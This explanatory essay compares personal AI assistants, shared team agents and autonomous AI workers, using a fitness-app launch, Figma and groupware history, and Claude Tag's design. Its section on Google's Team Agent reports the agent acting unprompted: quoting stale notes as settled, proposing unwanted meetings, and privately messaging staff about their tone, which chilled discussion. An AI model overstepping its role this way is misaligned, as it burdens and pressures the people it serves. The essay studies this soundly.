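# AI in teams of specialists: a shared layer across roles or a lone autonomous worker

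## Ways to give AI a place in a team of specialists

Most products need several kinds of expertise. A new feature in a phone app, for example, needs design, programming, legal review and marketing, and few people do all four well, so firms build teams of specialists. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps to reach a goal, can now do much of the work in many of these roles. A team that adopts them can give each specialist a private assistant, share one AI that the whole team can see and direct, or hand the whole job to an AI that works alone and review the result.

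### Why teams divide work and what that costs

Specialists gain from practice, which is why a surgeon outperforms a doctor who operates only occasionally. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) presents a small model of this gain. In the model, making a product requires many tasks, all of them indispensable, so total output equals the output of the slowest task. A person working alone has to divide learning time and working time among all the tasks. In a team of n people, each member takes 1/n of the tasks and can spend n times as long on each. Members use some of that time to get better at their tasks, so output per person rises with the size of the team. In the paper's worked example, it grows as n to the power θ, where θ measures how much practice raises productivity.

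On that reasoning alone, everybody in the market should join one enormous team. Coordination cost stops this: the time and errors that arise because several people must fit their work together. Becker and Murphy write net output per member as

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialising, which rises with team size n and with general knowledge H, and C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. The best team size is the point where one more specialist would add as much to C as to B. Part of C comes from conflicting interests, since members slack off when their share of the result shrinks. The rest comes from plain misunderstanding. Most paediatricians treat all childhood diseases, because parents often cannot tell which specialist a sick child needs. Some economists who study law take a law degree as well, and so do the coordinating in one head.

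*The Demand for Coordination* models broad jobs and intensive communication as supporting each other. In this model, easier communication often makes jobs broader, so it does not necessarily lead to more specialists.

The benefit of specialising also depends on the work. In the field experiment behind *Automation Enables Specialization*, supermarket cashiers who only scanned purchases, and no longer took payments, became over 10 per cent more productive at scanning. Liu (2025), in *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, followed 64,400 teams on GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code, and examined what happened when teams switched on a feature that spreads tasks evenly among their members. Specialisation fell, but the quantity of output rose by 21 per cent, its quality by 4 per cent and communication within the team by 13 per cent. The draft is preliminary,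 and the teams chose whether to adopt the feature. Liu matched them with similar teams that did not, which reduces the risk that the teams already differed but does not remove it. The tasks were also all software tasks, and a developer who usually works on servers can take on interface work, so the result may not hold for teams whose members cannot do each other's jobs, such as engineers and lawyers.

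Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, use the term "functional roles" for jobs that members cannot swap because each needs its own expertise. Teams with functional roles depend on hand-offs, in which one person or AI passes unfinished work to another. The next person needs both the file and the context to continue the work, including what people decided and why. The file usually arrives, but the reasons for those decisions often stay in somebody's inbox.

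### One launch, three arrangements

A designer, an engineer, a lawyer and a marketer might launch a fitness app feature that lets runners share their routes with friends. The designer draws a screen with a switch for sharing, the engineer builds it, and the marketer writes the announcement. The lawyer notices that a route starting at a runner's front door reveals their address, and decides that sharing must stay off until the user turns it on. That decision affects the screen, the code and the announcement. If the lawyer emails only the words "default off", the engineer may switch sharing on for existing users because "default" seems to apply only to new ones, and the marketer may promise that friends will see every run.

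A personal assistant is AI that one person uses privately for their own part of the work. When four teammates each have one, the designer has ten versions of the screen by lunch and the engineer finishes a day early. The lawyer talks through the address problem with an assistant and gets a good answer, but the reasoning stays in the lawyer's chat history. The team still has the same hand-offs and the same two-word email, with more work arriving at each desk. Such an assistant is also less private than it looks. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, lists several ways other people become involved: they use the same assistant, their information sits in a folder the assistant can open, or the assistant deals with them on its user's behalf.

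A shared layer is AI that works across a team's roles and that all members can see, instruct and correct, while each specialist keeps a role. A shared agent is an AI agent that serves as this layer and has its own account, memory and permissions. In the launch, the designer asks the agent in the team's chat for a first version of the screen and the code behind it. The lawyer replies that sharing must be off by default, including for existing users, because routes reveal home addresses. The agent changes the screen, the code and the draft announcement, and the marketer sees the change and the reason for it before promising anything. But the marketer wants sharing on from the start because it would bring in new users, and says so in the same chat. The agent now has two conflicting instructions and needs a rule for whose to follow.

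An autonomous worker is AI that receives a whole job and returns a finished result without people taking part in between. For example, a product manager writes a brief for route sharing, and some hours later the AI returns screens, tested code, a legal memo and a campaign, with no handoffs between people. Whether sharing is on or off by default depends on the brief and on how well the AI handled the legal question. People still do the verification, which means checking the AI's output before anyone uses it, but the product manager who checks it may know no law.

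Research on "human-AI teams" is a poor guide to these differences because it often omits what distinguishes one arrangement from another. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers, and in 34 of them the team was one person with one AI. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. They chose the papers for variety, so the share may be different for the whole field. They recommend recording who sees the output, who can accept or override it, and who is responsible. The table lists these details and a few others for the pure form of each arrangement.

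| | Personal assistant | Shared layer | Autonomous worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The specialist, for their own part | Any member; some shared agents also start tasks unprompted | Whoever commissions the whole job |
| Who sees it under way | One person | Every member with access | Usually nobody |
| Who may correct it | That person | Any member, under a rule for conflicts | Nobody until the result comes back |
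| Where the context is | In separate private chats and files | In a common thread and the agent's memory | In the brief and the AI's working record |
| Who checks | The specialist, before the hand-off | The specialists, during the work and at the end | The person who commissioned the job, or a reviewer, at the end |
| Who answers for the result | Each specialist, for their own part | Each specialist for their field; the whole needs a named owner | The person or firm that commissioned the job |

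### How much the AI does alone, and how many people direct it

The three arrangements differ both in how much the AI does without a person and in how many people can see and direct it. Placing them on a single line from human work to AI work, with the shared layer somewhere in the middle, merges these two differences.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the work, an approver signs off, and an observer watches. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from ability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. But the scale covers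 only one user, so an agent that consults a single engineer and an agent that consults a team of four would be at the same level.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, drew automation and human control as two separate axes, objecting to the single line many designers assumed, on which more automation must mean less control. Shneiderman argued that a good design can score high on both, as a surgical robot does when it lets the surgeon make a more precise cut. This is a precedent for splitting the line in this case, but the split is slightly different because the control axis measures how much control people have, not how many people have it.

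The number matters because it changes what the agent has to work out. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, use the economists' word "principal" for a person whose goals an agent serves. With one principal, the agent looks for the action that this person values most. With several, it has to find the action a that maximises a weighted sum,

Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a)

where Uᵢ is the value of the action to user i and wᵢ is that user's weight. It must also keep to rules about whose instruction takes precedence and who may learn what. Somebody has to set those weights and rules. On home addresses the lawyer's word might override the marketer's, and on the colour of the button it might count for nothing. Developers have mostly trained today's models on conversations with one user, and the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested fold everybody's messages into a single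 user's turn, with names attached.

An agent can have high autonomy while many people direct it. *Introducing Claude Tag*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent the company sells for use in the workplace chat program Slack. Claude Tag breaks a request into stages and works through them by itself, while anyone in the channel can see what it is doing. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent at Google that over 20 teams had each adopted. It filed bug reports and scheduled meetings without being asked, and one participant compared it to an intern who takes orders from nine people.

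Personal assistants can also be highly autonomous. An engineer may leave a private agent to write code overnight, and it remains a personal assistant as long as it does the engineer's part of the launch. Whether an agent is shared or an autonomous worker depends partly on what people do. If all four specialists stop reading the channel, their shared agent is effectively an autonomous worker.

A team can share an AI and still keep some work private. The newsletter writer fdaudens suggests that a reporter start in a private space for sensitive sources and early hunches, then open a shared one when the story becomes a team effort. The lawyer in the launch would probably also want a private space for confidential advice.

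### The case for sharing and the case for working alone

No known study compares a shared agent with an autonomous worker in standing professional teams. The case for each rests on argument and on evidence about parts of the question.

The case for a shared layer rests on the judgment that specialists add when they hand work to each other. A reporter's story gains from an editor's challenge and a lawyer's caution. fdaudens argues that these are different forms of judgment, not just different tasks, so a reporter who does everything in a private chat may lose them. In the launch, nobody had written down that routes reveal addresses, but the lawyer knew to look for it. A shared layer lets the lawyer raise this while a change still takes only one message, and it keeps the reason where the engineer and the marketer can find it. Anthropic, which sells a product in this area, makes a related point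 in its training course. It says that private use of AI speeds up one person but can keep information from the rest of the team, which does more harm as the team grows.

Some experimental evidence supports handling everyone's requests in one place. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with groups in which each simulated user had a separate agent. The single agent did better in all four test settings. In one, where researchers drew on a common computing budget, it reached 64 per cent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, against 30 per cent for separate agents that could message each other. But in a simulated clinic, firmer booking rules in their instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. The users also had competing requests, whereas the four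 specialists are trying to ship one feature. The experiment is therefore a reason to be wary of giving the specialists four personal assistants that have to coordinate among themselves. It does not favour the shared layer over the autonomous worker, because both keep the whole job with one AI.

The case for the autonomous worker is that it saves time and money. An agent that has to wait for a lawyer's reply can work only as fast as the lawyer, and having four people read one channel means paying four salaries. Becker and Murphy's formula makes the argument more precise. Specialising pays because people have limited time to learn, so someone who does everything gets little practice at any of it. An AI system that has already learned design, programming, law and marketing doesn't have that limit. The benefit of specialising (B) then stops rising with team size (n), while coordination costs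 (C) keep rising. In that case, as Becker and Murphy note, the efficient team has one member. Mistakes are also easier to fix. If the product manager finds that sharing is on by default, the AI can redo the screen, the code and the campaign without calling a meeting.

The weak point is the jagged frontier, meaning that AI does well on some tasks and badly on others that look equally hard. One participant in the Google study described agents that are great at debugging but get social norms wrong, a combination seldom found in a person. In Becker and Murphy's model, the weakest task determines the output of the whole. An AI that does excellent work in three of the four roles but misses the front-door problem in the fourth will release users' home addresses unless the person who checks the result knows what the lawyer knew.

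## What shared design files and earlier group software changed

Teams shared work through software long before AI agents existed. In product design, the best-known success is Figma, a browser-based design program that lets many people edit the same file at once. Most group software sold in the 1980s and 1990s did much worse. Both histories help in judging a shared layer because they show what happens when specialists move their work from private files into a common place.

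### From emailed copies to one live file

Before browser-based tools, a design was usually a file on the designer's computer. To share it, the designer exported a picture or emailed a copy, which went out of date with the next change. In the fitness app launch, the engineer would have built from the last emailed copy, and the lawyer would have seen the screen only if somebody thought to send it.

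Figma began with a similar arrangement. According to its launch announcement (Figma, 2016), the first version downloaded the document, let the user edit it locally and periodically uploaded the whole file, much as many designers already shared files through syncing services such as Dropbox. People overwrote each other's work without realising it, or sent colleagues links that opened an old version because the latest save hadn't finished. The company considered a "baton-passing" mode with one editor at a time, but spent a year building simultaneous editing, which it released in September 2016. Everyone in a file can see everyone else's cursor. A new personal file still starts out private, and its owner chooses who may view or edit it.

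Designers had not asked for live shared files. Figma co-founder Evan Wallace recalled in a later engineering post that, if anything, people hated the idea because they expected "hovering art directors" and design by committee. Wallace supported live files partly because they helped people outside design. Anyone with the link could check the current state of a project without interrupting the designer, and copywriters and developers could take part.

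### How the file settles conflicting edits

Wallace's post also explains how the editing works. A Figma document is a tree, with pages under the document and objects, such as buttons and blocks of text, under each page. Every object has an identifier and a set of properties, such as colour or width. The document is therefore equivalent to a long table with rows of the form

(object, property, value)

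A server holds the authoritative copy of the document. When someone opens the document, their browser downloads it, then sends each change they make to the server, which passes it on to everyone else. Two changes conflict only if they set the same property of the same object. If they do, the server keeps the one it receives last. The designer can recolour a button while the marketer makes it wider, and the document keeps both changes.

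The browser shows a user's own change immediately. Until the server confirms it, the browser discards incoming changes to the same property, because applying them would make the screen flicker between old and new values. When someone reconnects after working offline, the browser downloads a fresh copy of the file and reapplies their offline edits.

Under this rule the server never blends two values. If a text reads B and one person changes it to AB while another changes it to BC, the result is AB or BC, never ABC. Text editors such as Google Docs use a more complicated method to combine such edits, but Figma's engineers decided that a design tool didn't need it. Undo was harder for them, because a simple redo restores what one user did earlier and so may overwrite what colleagues have done since. They decided that if a user undoes many steps, copies something and then redoes everything, the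 document must end up as it was before the undo.

These rules keep everybody's copy identical, but they don't make the design coherent. Suppose the lawyer sets the sharing switch to "off" while the marketer rewrites the caption beneath it to say that friends will see every run. The server accepts both edits because they change different objects, so everybody's copy now contains the same contradiction, which somebody still has to notice.

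### Who came to use Figma, and whether their jobs merged

Figma reported more than 13 million monthly active users in the filing for its 2025 share offering, and two-thirds of them were not designers. Developers made up 30 per cent, according to Gustafson in *Figma IPO*, which leaves slightly more than a third for product managers, marketers, writers and everyone else. An active user is anyone who opened at least one of the company's products during the month, so a lawyer who once followed a link to look at a screen counts the same as a designer who works there all day. Figma also sells whiteboard and presentation tools, which people can use without opening a design. Although the figures are good evidence that many more people could see the work, they are weak evidence about who did the designing.

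Figma's price list suggests that jobs in product teams stayed fairly distinct. Gustafson describes a full seat with every tool, a developer seat for engineers, a content seat for marketers, a cheaper seat for lighter use and a free one for people who only view and comment. These divisions would make little sense if everyone in a product team now did the same work, though a vendor also has its own reasons to divide up its customers.

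Non-designers now do some of the drafting. Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026) to investors state that non-designers created nearly 60 per cent of the files made in 2025 in Figma Make, an AI tool for building working prototypes. At the technology company Cisco, product managers make a rough version and designers refine it in the same file. Live files had not ended the hand-off to engineers. According to the same remarks, the software company GitHub still spent hours going back and forth at that stage until it linked its designs to production code, which its AI agents can now use. These are a vendor's examples of satisfied customers, and they don't compare the same jobs before and after the tools were adopted.

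People in different roles also responded differently to the same features of older office software. *Managerial Use and Emerging Norms* (Grudin, 2016) draws on six months of observation and 20 interviews at the aircraft maker Boeing in 1997 and 1998, along with earlier data from two software companies. Employees with nobody reporting to them loved the calendar's pop-up reminders, while managers' assistants, who kept track of the time all day, found them a nuisance. About 90 per cent of Boeing employees kept their calendars open to colleagues, but executives closed theirs because even the names of the people they met could be sensitive. One executive secretary was trying to end the use of emailed invitations because her boss could now accept a risky meeting with a click, although an assistant who worked with her loved them.

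Grudin suggested that developers treat such a program as three separate applications. The parallel with a designer and a lawyer is loose, because they differ by field and Boeing's three groups differed by rank. Still, years of using the same calendar had not made the Boeing groups' work alike.

### Why so much group software disappointed

Figma is an unusual case. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) examined why the research field of computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) had produced so many expensive disappointments. Grudin's main example was the automatic meeting scheduler, which searches everyone's electronic calendar for a time when all are free. The person who calls the meeting, usually a manager, benefits, but the subordinates have to maintain electronic calendars they would not otherwise keep. If they don't, their days appear free and the program books meetings over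 their other commitments.

Grudin found the same mismatch elsewhere. A spoken comment attached to a document saves the speaker time, but the listener can't skim it and has to type out any corrections. Email was the exception, since almost everyone both sends and receives it. Firms often force people to do the extra work when they install a large central system, and they create new job descriptions and hire new staff to support it. They rarely reorganise for a meeting scheduler. Grudin preferred to make sure that every user benefits directly, and to cut the extra work as far as possible.

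According to Grudin, companies kept building these tools because the managers who approved them pictured themselves as the users. They saw the convenience and overlooked the work the tools would create for others. Testing rarely corrected this mistake, because an hour in a laboratory is enough to watch one person use a spreadsheet, but a group's habits and politics take days or weeks to appear.

One project-management system failed in a way that designers of AI agents might recognise. An employee who reported a priority problem began to receive automatic requests to send progress reports to the chief executive, so employees promptly stopped reporting problems. When the system flagged the lack of reports, they wrote small programs that passed its checks by opening files and changing the dates. The company eventually withdrew the system.

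Even a tool that would benefit everyone equally can fail because early users may give up before enough colleagues have joined, as Grudin pointed out in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*. Each person may also benefit most from a shared database by reading what others enter and adding nothing. Some teams also have reasons not to record how they make decisions. One management group planned to log the arguments for and against each decision, then dropped the idea because its manager wanted to project a strong consensus. A shared layer that preserves a team's context would also preserve such disagreements.

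*Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) studied a large consulting firm, which the paper calls Alpha, as it tried to pool its expertise. Alpha gave all its consultants Lotus Notes, a program that combined email with shared databases and discussions. Orlikowski conducted 91 interviews over five months in 1991, before and just after one office received the software. The consultants used email enthusiastically but hardly used Notes to share what they knew.

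Some consultants at Alpha had little idea what Notes was for. One asked whether it was a new version of the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, and the training taught it much like a personal tool. The firm's incentives also discouraged sharing. Alpha judged consultants largely by the hours they billed to clients, and they could not bill time spent on Notes. Consultants below the top rank also competed for a few promotions, and those who did not rise were expected to leave. One said that anyone who put their information in a Notes database would "lose power". Others worried that a colleague would catch a mistake, or would reuse their advice in another city without knowing its caveats.

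Alpha's technologists, who had no billable hours and no such promotion contest, did use Notes to exchange expertise, which strengthens the case that incentives mattered. They presumably also understood the software better, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of incentives. Orlikowski cautioned that the study covered only early use and that habits might change.

### When sharing did take hold

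Lotus Notes did much better in the customer support department of a software company that Orlikowski (1995), in *Evolving with Notes*, calls Zeta. The department's specialists, about 50 by the end of the study, used a system built in Notes to log every step they took on a customer's problem, including those that hadn't worked. Managers made the quality of these records part of performance reviews. In two years the database grew from about 4,000 records to 35,000, and specialists estimated that they could resolve between 35 and 75 per cent of calls just by searching it.

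At Zeta, the people who wrote the records were also the people who needed them. One specialist searched for an error message, found an old case that matched it exactly, and was annoyed that its notes were useless. She then checked who had written them and found that she had. Colleagues retold the story as a lesson in documenting properly.

The shared records had drawbacks. Some specialists felt watched, and many censored what they wrote because they knew other departments might read it later. Newer staff relied on the database so heavily that when a server crashed, they came out of their offices not knowing what to do. More experienced colleagues looked for a pattern across several cases before trusting an answer, and judged entries partly by who had written them. Sharing records was also easier at Zeta than it would be in a mixed team. Its specialists all did similar work in a department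 that was already cooperative, so they could understand one another's notes.

Shared calendars eventually became widely used. In the 1980s, only about one in four employees without managerial duties used an electronic calendar at the company whose data Grudin had relied on. *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (Palen and Grudin, 2017) estimates that by the mid-1990s at least 75 per cent of staff at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems used one, based on what survey respondents reported about their colleagues. Senior management had not ordered them to. The newer calendars worked with email and issued reminders, which 93 per cent of Microsoft's developers considered important, so keeping one had become worthwhile even for someone who never called a meeting. These private benefits were only part of the explanation, because users put pressure on the rest once enough people had joined,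 and company-wide networks had also improved.

Figma spread in a similar order. Contrary Research reports that the company first sought out individual designers, encouraged them to try the program on side projects, and charged nothing for the first two years after launch. Designers could benefit from it before their team joined.

### How far the comparison with a shared agent holds

A shared agent and a shared design file both give a team one place to find the current work, but the agent may preserve more of the context. In a Figma file, the engineer would see a switch set to "off" but would not learn why, or whether the setting applied to existing users, unless somebody had left a comment. The thread with a shared agent contains the message in which the lawyer explained both. The lawyer wrote that message to get the screen changed, so recording the reason took no extra effort. The shared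 agent therefore removes some of the clerical work that made the meeting scheduler fail.

The remaining work falls unevenly. The lawyer has to correct the agent's mistakes and follow a thread that is mostly about buttons and campaigns, chiefly for the benefit of whoever is responsible for the launch. If the firm judges its lawyers by the number of contracts they review, Alpha's experience suggests that the lawyer will soon stop reading the thread. A personal assistant mostly avoids this problem because the person who instructs it also benefits. An autonomous worker avoids it too, until someone has to check the result. Grudin's argument implies that the shared layer is the hardest of the three arrangements to get a whole team to use.

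Teammates can also look at the agent's work without interrupting anyone, as they can with a live design file. How much they see will probably depend on the product's default settings. At Sun, colleagues could by default read every entry in each other's calendars, while at Microsoft they saw only which hours were free. More than 80 per cent of users at each company kept the default, according to Palen and Grudin. Besides scheduling meetings, Sun's staff used the extra detail to work out where a colleague was or whether they could interrupt. Zeta's experience suggests that this visibility has a drawback. A lawyer who knows that the whole company can read the thread may leave out a half-formed doubt, even though the team might need to hear it.

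Giving more people access is riskier with a shared agent than with a design file. Most non-designers who open a design file can look and comment without doing much harm, but a marketer's one-line request to an agent can change the code. Grudin's later paper describes a milder version of this problem with NetMeeting, which let any participant in an online meeting take control of the shared screen. The first time one team used it, people took control from the manager and from each other, some of them by accident. The next version offered several ways to assign control, and shared agents need similar rules.

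The analogy fails because a design file does not act. Every value in a Figma document comes from a user, whereas an agent writes things that nobody on the team wrote. Given two edits, AB and BC, it may well produce ABC. That can be useful, for example if it finds wording for the sharing switch that satisfies both the lawyer and the marketer. But it can also misread the discussion and apply "default off" only to new users, as the engineer might. Figma's rule that the latest edit wins offers little help here. It works in Figma because most edits change separate properties, but one instruction to an agent may change the screen, the code and the announcement together. Under that rule, the marketer could overrule the lawyer on home addresses just by giving a later instruction.

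An agent therefore needs a kind of supervision that a file does not, because no one can undo an announcement the agent has emailed to customers the way a designer can undo a colour change.

Figma's success also doesn't show that a team would do better than an AI working alone. Its live files competed with emailed and synced copies, not with software that could design a screen by itself. The history does support shared work over private copies, which is a reason to prefer a shared layer to four personal assistants.

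The possibility of replacement also changes specialists' incentives to share what they know. Alpha's consultants kept their expertise from colleagues who might win a promotion ahead of them. A specialist who corrects a shared agent may suspect that the firm will eventually replace them with it. Zeta got its staff to write things down by rewarding good records, but those staff had much less reason to fear that the database would replace them.

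## How an AI agent shared by a whole team works and where it fails

The design of a shared agent determines who else sees what specialists write and how long the agent keeps it. This affects what they are willing to tell it. Three products released in 2026 each give a whole team access to AI in a different way.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June, puts one Claude in each Slack channel for everyone to use. Cat Wu, who heads product for two of the company's other agents, told Fortune (2026) that those were "very single-player", whereas colleagues can join in and steer this one. One employee can also continue a task that another left half finished. Anthropic reports that an internal version creates 65 per cent of its product team's code. This suggests that the people who built the tool use it heavily, but the figure doesn't measure quality.

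Slack Code followed in August. When someone tags a coding agent in a conversation, Slack opens a new channel for that task. The channel carries over the context of the original conversation, and the agent posts code changes and working previews there for people to review (Slack, 2026). Salesforce (2026), which owns Slack, lists Claude Code, Devin, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT among the agents that can work in these channels. Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* presents the channels as a place for product managers and designers as well as developers.

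OpenAI announced ChatGPT Space in September. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, describes pages that people and AI edit together, with comments and help from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or OpenAI's always-on agents, called Dots. This makes Space more like a live design file with AI inside it than a colleague in a chat channel. The agents described in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* fit the definition of a shared agent better, because a team builds them once and then uses them together in ChatGPT or Slack.

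### An account of its own

A personal assistant usually uses its user's access. If an engineer connects a calendar and a code repository, the assistant can open whatever the engineer can open there. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons this doesn't work for a shared agent. When several people direct the agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones to use. The agent also keeps working, and sometimes starts new tasks, long after the person who asked has logged off.

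Claude Tag therefore has its own identity, and an administrator sets up an account for it in each system it needs. It posts in Slack as the Claude app and proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App. The administrator can shut it out of every system by revoking that one identity. Team Agent, the Google agent that Qadri and colleagues studied, also had its own account, and people could share a file with it as they would with a coworker.

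### What the agent can read

Administrators set Claude Tag's access by channel. Public channels in a workspace share one identity, while each private channel has its own. In the legal department's private channel, the agent might be able to open contracts but not code.

Access therefore depends on the channel, not on the person asking. A member who cannot open a repository can still ask the agent to read it if the channel has access. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work with many people. If an administrator connects the fitness app's launch channel to the legal department's files so that the agent can check the rule on route sharing, the marketer can also ask the agent about anything else in those files.

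Anthropic suggests that administrators limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. This protects the files, but it restricts a mixed team more than a team of similar people, because a lawyer, an engineer and a marketer may have little access in common. The company also plans to check the permissions of whoever makes the request. That would stop the marketer from asking for a contract, but the marketer could still read the agent's reply to the lawyer in the same thread.

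The agent may also work without having read everything it has access to. When someone tags Claude partway through a long thread, it receives only some of the messages, and Anthropic advises users to repeat anything critical. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, the agent received up to 50 messages from the start of the thread, so it could miss a decision the team had just made. The agent also stops reading a channel's main conversation about 100 messages after its own last post there, and starts again when someone tags it. All four specialists may therefore be able to see the lawyer's explanation while the agent works without it.

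### What it remembers

Claude Tag keeps short notes for each channel, such as who owns what and what its members have decided. It saves some notes by itself and others when a member tells it to. A standing instruction applies to everyone's threads in the channel. If the lawyer tells the agent to remember that route sharing stays off until the user turns it on, the designer's next thread starts with that rule. But anyone in the channel can change the notes, so the marketer could delete that rule.

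Anthropic advises users to keep saved instructions short because long ones crowd out everything else, but a short note is likely to contain the rule and leave out the reason behind it. The agent can look up transcripts of earlier sessions, but it can't search their full text, so somebody has to suggest a topic or a date. Anthropic also warns that a note from a few weeks ago may refer to an owner or a convention that no longer exists, and recommends reviewing notes regularly, perhaps weekly.

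Anthropic used to make all memory from public channels available throughout the workspace, according to its earlier page *What Claude Tag remembers*. Under the newer rules, notes about one channel stay with that channel, and only matters that concern the whole workspace, such as company-wide conventions, go into shared notes.

### How a job starts and who can steer it

A job usually starts when someone tags the agent and says what they need. The agent opens a sandbox, an isolated temporary computer, and works there with the channel's tools. For a longer task, it posts a checklist in the thread and ticks off items. Each thread has a separate session, and sessions do not share their work directly. If the designer and the marketer each start a thread about the same screen, the results may not fit together.

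The agent can also start work without a request. A schedule or a change in a code repository can trigger it, and in an optional "ambient" mode it follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Google's Team Agent took more initiative. It could create a project document when it detected a brainstorming session in the chat, or warn a team that its work had departed from earlier design decisions.

The products also differ in when a person has to approve an action. According to Anthropic, an administrator approves routine actions in Claude Tag in advance, and a program checks each action and can block it. People in the thread don't have to approve each action, but code usually arrives as a draft that a person has to accept. Salesforce requires a person to approve changes in Slack Code before they take effect.

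Anyone in the channel can redirect a running job by replying in its thread. In Anthropic's example, one employee asks for a summary of the tasks left before a launch, and four minutes later a colleague asks the agent to include some suppliers' quotes. Claude adds them and delivers one summary. This works because the two requests are compatible. When the lawyer wants sharing off and the marketer wants it on, both have equal power to redirect the job. Either can also press a Stop button, and the agent then posts the name of the person who pressed it.

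On the more expensive plan, an administrator can choose which members may use the agent. But this setting can't give different members priority on different subjects, as the launch should. The team could save its own rules for whose instructions take priority as a standing instruction, but anyone in the channel could edit it.

When someone edits a Slack message, Claude receives a note that includes the old wording. When someone deletes a reply, Claude isn't told and keeps the version it has already read, so a member who wants to withdraw an instruction has to say so in a new reply. If a lawyer deletes a careless sentence about a client, it disappears from Slack but stays in the session's transcript, which Anthropic stores.

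### Whose name goes on the work

The agent has its own accounts, so its work appears under its own name. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* explains that code changes show the Claude GitHub App as their author and link to the Slack thread where the request began. Administrators can see a log of what the agent did and who requested each task.

When Claude posts a message in another channel, a line beneath it names the person it acted for. If the request came from a thread, that is the last person who addressed Claude. If a lawyer spends an hour correcting an announcement and a marketer then writes "post it", the line names only the marketer. A link to the thread lets readers see who else contributed. These records show who asked for what, but not who is accountable for a mistake.

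### How private conversations stay out of group memory

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude Tag works much like a personal assistant rather than a shared agent. It uses the person's own connected tools and keeps separate notes. The table summarises how Anthropic separates these settings.

| Where someone asks | Whose access the agent uses | Notes it reads | Notes it can add to | Name on the work |
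|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public channel | Its own | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's and the workspace's | The agent's |
| Private channel | Its own, for that channel | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's only | The agent's |
| Direct message | The user's | Those for that conversation | Those for that conversation | The user's, except on proposed code changes |

Information can therefore flow from the workspace into a private channel but not back out through the agent's notes. OpenAI made a similar choice for an earlier product, promising in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that the assistant never shares a user's personal memory with others in a group chat.

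Anthropic has since relaxed part of this separation. At first, Claude could use a person's personal connections only in direct messages. It can now also use them in a channel for that person's own tasks, with their permission. This lets a lawyer bring one private document into the launch thread, but everyone in the thread can then read whatever Claude posts from it.

Separation has a drawback for a team of specialists. If the legal department discusses route sharing in its private channel, the agent in the launch channel won't have the legal reasoning in its notes. A lawyer has to relay it, which is the kind of hand-off the shared agent was supposed to replace.

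### What happened when Google's teams used one

Qadri and colleagues studied what happened when existing teams at Google worked with an AI agent called Team Agent. It ran in over 20 teams for five months, during which people and the agent together produced more than 41,000 conversational turns. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics.

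Eleven of the 17 interviewees were software engineers, and the rest were programme managers, research scientists and one product manager. None was a designer, lawyer or marketer. The interviews are therefore good evidence about sharing an agent among colleagues, but weaker evidence about sharing one among specialists who barely understand each other's fields.

Participants valued the agent most for keeping track of things. One engineer had posted a design document in the chat, where it got buried. A month later, a senior colleague asked the agent for a good design document. The agent found this one, and the colleague approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread. It also told one participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and it helped another team find a bug in a way the participant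 thought no human would have tried.

The same agent often misjudged what it read. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and quoted old or speculative notes as though they were settled. It also mistook successive drafts for contradictions. On one team, developers arrived in the morning to a pile of comments about supposed errors, which took time away from their work. In the launch, such an agent might find an early sketch with sharing switched on and cite it to contradict the lawyer.

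The agent also misunderstood people's roles. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although an executive wouldn't be the one fixing them. This matters for specialised teams because an agent that works across roles has to know who does what, which it can't learn from an organisation chart.

The agent also mistook debate for conflict. When colleagues added different points of view, it suggested a meeting to resolve their disagreement, which they then had to turn down. This mistake is particularly bad for a shared layer, because the case for having one depends on specialists challenging each other. If the lawyer and the marketer do argue in a meeting instead, the thread may record the outcome without the reasons.

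Some of the damage came from how people responded to the agent. When it reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stayed silent, so the person who had asked got no help. The agent also sent private messages about people's tone, including one about a sarcastic joke. One participant began to feel they had to be positive all the time, and another suspected the team was using its chat less. Others moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent, much as Zeta's support specialists had censored records that other departments might read.

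It was also unclear who was in charge. The participant who described an intern taking orders from nine people had also asked the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant did not know where in its memory the change was stored. Some people resented being directed by software, while others wanted it to challenge them as a good programme manager would.

Team Agent's developers deliberately gave it an unusual amount of initiative, partly to see how people would react. An agent that waited to be tagged would not have left the unwanted comments or proposed the unwanted meetings, though it might still have quoted an old document. It would also have lost some of the benefits, because Qadri and colleagues trace both Team Agent's greatest successes and its worst failures to its initiative.

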